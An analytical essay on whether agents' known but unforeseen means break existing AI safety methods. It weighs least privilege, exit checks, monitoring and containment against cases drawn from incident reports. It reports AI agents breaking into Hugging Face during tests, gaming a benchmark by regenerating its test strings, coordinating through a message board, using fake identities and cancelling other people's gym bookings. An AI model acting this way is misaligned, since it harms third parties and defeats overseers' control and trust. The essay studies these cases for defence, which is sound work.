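Other parts of the companies' rules do not distinguish known means from new ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into one category and lists cybersecurity and loss of control over AI systems separately. Anthropic's threshold for models that might commit sabotage depends on how much people rely on a system, what it can access and how capable it is of acting covertly.

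## Whether a means that is known but unforeseen is a break for safety

The companies' rules on weapons become stricter when a model could help make something new. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm mostly with methods that were already documented, and the difficulty was that the test's designers had not planned for them. Such unforeseen means are a qualitative break only if earlier safety methods fail against them in principle, however much the problem grows.

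### Three nested sets

Imagine three sets of means. F contains those that the people responsible for an agent foresaw, K contains those that at least one person knows, and P contains all possible means. The designers know whatever they foresaw, so F lies inside K, and K lies inside P:

F ⊂ K ⊂ P

The calendar invitation in the example of the small shop lies in K but outside F. A means outside K is new to humanity.

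| What agents did | Did the people responsible foresee it? | Did anybody already know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerated a speed test's random strings before the clock started | No | Yes |
| Proved problem 1196 with a new walk down the divisors | They wanted a proof by any route | The ingredients, but apparently not the combination |
| Found the ART enzyme system through repeats in viral DNA | They wanted new enzyme systems | The method, yes; the system is in dispute |
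| Found old flaws in FreeBSD and other software | The testers wanted flaws; the software's makers had missed them | The classes of flaw, but probably not these flaws |
| Set up a message board during a cyber test | No, though some staff had seen one | Yes |
| Used fake identities in the AI Security Institute's tests | Unclear | Yes |

The table omits the 2025 espionage campaign because its operators chose the targets and approved each stage. In the other cases, the results closest to being new to humanity were ones people had asked for, and the unwelcome surprises came from known means. Selection may partly explain this pattern, since companies publish the discoveries they wanted, and an unwelcome means is hardest to notice when nobody knows of it.

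The Hugging Face attack fits the pattern less clearly, because the agents also used unreported flaws in the company's software, at least one of which belonged to a recorded class, template injection. Whether a means counts as known or new therefore depends on how precisely one describes it. This matters for defence, because an engineer who makes sure that a program never executes text from outsiders blocks every template injection, including those that nobody has found.

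### Move 37 and the chessboard

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the professional commentators, some of whom at first took it for a mistake. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, so AlphaGo had about 325 empty points to choose from, and it chose one that experts would hardly have considered. But the program could only name a point, and a person placed the stone.

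Anyone could have listed in advance every move AlphaGo could make on that turn. The shop's owners had no such list for their agent, even though sending a calendar invitation is something office workers do every day. So whether a means surprises experts doesn't determine whether it was on the designers' list.

AlphaGo's designers had allowed the move without foreseeing that it would be a good one. They did not need to think about it individually, because the rule that the program must name an empty point or pass covered it. Unlike a list of forbidden tricks, a boundary set by a rule can restrict means that nobody has thought of.

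In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses chess to draw nearly the same contrast. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A modern chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

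An agent is usually uncontainable because it is better at the task. Someone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making the same moves. But Yudkowsky allows that an agent less competent than people overall could still be unpredictable, because it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. This fits the Hugging Face agents better. They misjudged the scorer so badly that they attacked a company for information they did not need, and nobody at OpenAI predicted that.

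A small enough game limits even a perfect player, who can only draw at tic-tac-toe against someone who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds the condition that the player can't act outside the grid. A program playing the game runs on a physical computer, and if it could turn the computer's circuits into a radio, it would have many more options than nine squares. Agents in ExploitGym could also act outside their game. The rules allowed them to use one weakness per task, but the software around them only partly enforced this, and the environment turned out to be connected to the internet.

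### The case that nothing has broken

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest argument for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They want to prevent capable systems from gaining power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and they think engineers already have many ways to do this.

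Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker stops operations when some measure passes a threshold. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers for markets. These halt trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause, so they work against trading strategies that no regulator has imagined. Making an agent's actions reversible also works against means that no one has imagined.

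Narayanan and Kapoor also put the main defences where harm would occur. Against phishing, they recommend mail filters, browser protections and staff training instead of limits on what a model may write. People developed these defences over decades against human fraudsters. On this view, a known means that surprises an agent's designers will often meet an existing defence. The fake identities in the AI Security Institute's tests are an example, since checks that catch human impostors also work on programs.

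Employers face a similar problem. A company that hires a bookkeeper cannot list every way the bookkeeper could steal from it. Instead, it requires two signatures on large payments and pays an outsider to check the accounts, and these controls catch schemes that nobody at the company has thought of. Employees improvise constantly, often to their employer's benefit, and few people think this makes companies impossible to control.

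The comparison is weaker for a large group of agents. Two signatures protect a company only if the second person judges independently. Agents that run on the same model, as nearly all those on OpenAI's message board did, are likely to make the same mistakes. A bookkeeper who steals also risks prison and a ruined career, but probably nothing comparable restrains an agent whose run ends when it submits its answer.

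The events at OpenAI also count against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific claims. They imagined a robot that treats an order to fetch paperclips quickly as permission to steal, and predicted "immediate shutdown and redesign". But some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before the attack, and the tests continued. They also expected risks to arise mainly when organisations deploy AI, not while developers build it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

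Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. But they reject the view, common among security practitioners, that companies need only apply decades-old security methods to a new field. They say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and that control will keep pace with capabilities only if companies and governments invest in research, usable tools and organisations that adopt them, so their case for continuity now depends on that investment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

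It is easier to claim afterwards that known methods would have prevented the incident, because once investigators have reconstructed a route, someone can nearly always name a defence that blocks it. A fairer test is whether a careful engineer who knew nothing of message boards would have installed the defence anyway. Least privilege passes this test, since agents meant to work alone have no need to write to a service that others can read. Isolation from the internet differs because OpenAI intended it and it failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges both safeguards that were missing from the test and safeguards that were in place but failed.

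Kapoor and Narayanan also offer historical evidence in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They note that the internet brought entirely new classes of attack, such as worms, which spread by themselves from computer to computer. Societies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying people to report bugs and installing patches faster, rather than by restricting computers. Automated bug-finders, which do part of the job far better than people, became mainly tools for defenders.

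If worms were new to humanity when they appeared, they are a strong precedent, because defenders coped with a means outside K, which should be harder than coping with a known one. But the essay concedes that attackers had the upper hand for a while and that teenagers brought down major websites. Institutions coped after the damage was done, which is acceptable when the damage is a day without a search engine, but much less so for a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19.

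The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, does not require anyone to know where a risk will come from. Another critic objects in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual effects do not show that a technology is like earlier ones. That is logically correct, but it does not refute the argument here, which rests on the defences and not on how gradual the effects are.

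### The case that the old safety argument has failed

A lift controller can open or close the doors, move the car up or down, and stop it. An engineer can write out every state of the lift and every command, then check that no sequence opens the doors while the car is moving. This safety argument is complete because the list covers every action the controller can take. It also helps that a broken controller usually just stops, which leaves the passengers inconvenienced but mostly safe.

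Nobody can make a safety case for an agent with a command line by checking every possible action. The 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard allow about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ commands of 100 characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many useful ones to check, and what each one does depends on the software that receives it.

Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier (2026) come close to this argument in their essay *AIs as Modern Genies*. They write that nobody who gives an agent a task can list every restriction it needs in advance, just as King Midas could not when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Traditional software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas agents increasingly fail by carrying on. One of their examples is an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings, which is a very well-known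 means.

This shows that one kind of safety argument fails for agents, but engineers had already lost the ability to list everything a program might do well before agents arrived. Any program connected to the internet faces human attackers who choose their own means, and a buffer overflow lets them make it do things its designers never listed. Security engineers learned to work without a complete list. With agents, the unpredictable party is now inside the system and holds whatever permissions the designers gave it. Companies have a similar problem with dishonest employees, though rarely with hundreds at once.

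Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, looks for a more fundamental obstacle. He treats the unpredictability of AI, which he also calls cognitive uncontainability, as one of several impossibility results and relates it to Rice's theorem. The theorem says that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a particular output.

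Rice's theorem matters less here because safety does not require prediction. The shop's owners do not have to predict what their agent will write if a person reads each message before it is sent. This check can enforce any rule whose violation is visible at the time of the action, such as a ban on sending files outside the company. It is much less effective at enforcing a rule against misleading a customer, because the checker would have to know what the agent left out and how the customer will understand the message.

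The checkpoint must also be at the point where messages are sent, and the shop's owners got this wrong. Dr K Ramarao Kanneganti, the chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, says in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine* that the crucial distinction is between giving an agent information and giving it authority. An AI that drafts an e-mail differs from one that can send it. The owners followed this principle by withholding the authority to send mail, but they did not realise that permission to edit a calendar included it.

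Least privilege therefore requires knowing what each permission allows, but not foreseeing the agent's plan. For ordinary office software that knowledge exists, usually in a manual, but no one person has read all the manuals, and the agent may in effect have read more of them than its owners have.

### Means that people would not recognise

*Strong uncontainability* describes a stronger form of Yudkowsky's account. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use strategies that people would not expect to work even after hearing exactly what they are, unless someone also explained the missing facts. The paper's example is a person from the 10th century who wonders how someone in the 20th might cool a house. This person could suggest a colder site or a stream through the living room, but would not think of air conditioning. Even with an exact blueprint, they would not expect the machine to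 cool anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

None of the cases in the table meets this standard. Engineers understood a message board as soon as they saw one, and mathematicians understood the proof of problem 1196 within about three weeks. The counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture comes closest. Jacob Tsimerman had considered letting the degree of the number fields grow but was put off, so an expert who knew the central idea did not expect it to succeed. But unlike the observer in the 10th century, specialists already had the facts they needed to see why it worked.

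A means that relies on facts unknown to everyone lies outside K by definition, so the strong form, taken literally, cannot apply to a known but unforeseen means. It can apply relative to a particular team. Suppose the shop's owners had read the agent's log and seen that it created an event and added a guest. If they did not know that the calendar program sends invitations, they would not have understood from the log what the agent had done, much as a 10th-century reader would not have understood the blueprint. But they could have asked someone, because the missing fact about a known means is on record, and a reviewer with wide knowledge, human or machine, can supply it.

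The likelihood of the literal form depends on the domain. *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as a likely one, because the mind is complicated and the tricks people have found for influencing it were often surprising. It gives chemistry as an unlikely one, because the rules are known so precisely that even a very clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. History gives another reason to expect such means. People in the 10th century had the same brains as people in the 20th but could not have anticipated their methods, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know everything relevant. These are reasons to expect such means some day, but they don't establish when, or whether language-model agents will find them.

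### Breadth, cost and speed

On a third view, safety depends on how many known means an agent can try, and how cheaply and quickly it can try them. Hugging Face took this view of its own case, concluding that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. Its engineers stress the number of paths an agent can test, how quickly it replaces the ones that fail, and how much evidence defenders must then interpret.

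The figures support the part about numbers better than the part about speed. A few people working in shifts could have matched the attack's average pace, though most would give up during a long run of failures. Willison goes further and concludes that the best models without guardrails will find an exploit if one exists. A single successful attack is not enough evidence for that, and GPT-6 Astra failed most of the challenges the security company Irregular set it.

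Suppose a catalogue lists 200 known techniques and defenders have prepared for each. Ignoring order, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 ways to choose two of them and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 ways to choose three. In the last column, each defence stops its technique nine times out of ten, independently of the others, and a combination works only if every part gets through.

| Techniques combined | Possible combinations | Chance that a given one gets through | Expected number that get through |
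|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 19,900 | 0.01 | 199 |
| 3 | 1,313,400 | 0.001 | about 1,313 |

Each triple is a hundred times less likely to succeed than a single technique, yet far more triples succeed in total. Reviewing them all is impractical, because at one minute each, a reviewer working forty hours a week would need more than ten years, and one new technique in the catalogue would add 19,900 more. Most combinations would be pointless, such as a password cracker with a forged invoice for flowers, but a reviewer would have to look at them to find out.

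The table exaggerates the danger in one respect. All the triples that get through are made from the same 20 or so techniques that the defences fail to stop, so defenders who block those techniques also stop the triples. When an attack needs all its steps, blocking one is enough, so defences against individual techniques can cover combinations that nobody has examined.

Catalogues of forbidden techniques fail when no step looks like an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a phishing campaign in which a model scans public profiles, picks out people who have posted personal details and writes persuasive messages. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to show that a model cannot reliably refuse misuse. A catalogue has the same problem, because it will not list steps such as reading an order, creating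 an event or adding a guest.

A check on results can cover such chains. Every message has to leave the shop through some exit, and a shop has far fewer exits than routes to them. Defenders can then work from a list of exits instead of millions of combinations. That list can be wrong, as the calendar shows, but a team can realistically go through it and check whether each program can send anything to anyone.

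Detection also improves when it considers combinations of events. Hugging Face reports that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. An alarm for each suspicious event would have produced too much noise, since most of the agents' thousands of actions achieved nothing. A program had to relate the events to one another, and even then the alarm came late.

Under the definition used here, breadth, cost and speed do not produce a qualitative break, because more reviewers, quicker patches and better monitoring all help. They do defeat one earlier method, reviewing combinations one at a time, because it falls further behind with every addition to the catalogue. How close the other methods are to failing is an empirical question. Some software maintainers have already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, which is a warning that patching may not keep up.

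### Which safety measures survive

The three views disagree less about what to do than one might expect:

| Measure | If known defences suffice | If breadth, cost and speed decide | If unforeseen means are a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking techniques on a list | Works, as long as people extend the list | Works against single techniques; the list lags behind | Fails |
| Least privilege | Works | Works if someone checks what each permission really allows | Works only where the software enforces a boundary by rule |
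| Checks at exits, and reversible actions | Work | Work, and become more important | Work for harm that a checker can recognise |
| Monitoring | Works with known warning signs | Needs automation and a quick response | Has to look for departures from the task |
| Training agents to respect what people intend | A useful extra | A useful extra | Becomes a main defence |

Only the first row changes completely, from a method that works to one that fails. The cases also bear most directly on this row. The designers whose benchmark an agent beat by regenerating the test strings could have banned that trick, but the next agent might have found another. Zhong and colleagues blocked a range of tricks at once by hiding the test data and taking control of the scoring away from the agents.

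People who think alignment is the deeper problem will give the most weight to the last row. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* describes an old disagreement between researchers who try to make systems pursue what their developers intend and those who rely on external control. An agent that understood and respected the purpose of a restriction would not need the restriction spelled out. The shop's agent would have seen that the owners wanted to read every message, including invitations.

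This protection exists but is unreliable, since some of the Hugging Face agents refused to take part in an attack that others joined knowing it was outside their task. Raghavan and Schneier want to measure the weakness directly with a "genie coefficient", which would record how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. The score would not depend on a catalogue of means, but someone would still have to judge what the person meant, which Raghavan and Schneier say nobody has yet automated.

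Several old measures still work against a means that is known but unforeseen, and the evidence for a qualitative break is weak. The table offers less against means that people would not recognise even when shown them, because a checker at an exit could not identify the harm and a reviewer would have no manual to consult. The remaining option is to make the exits so few and so narrow that nothing interesting gets through. An agent under such limits could not run the shop's deliveries, and *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in containing an AI this way, under the best conditions, is nearer 20% or 80%.
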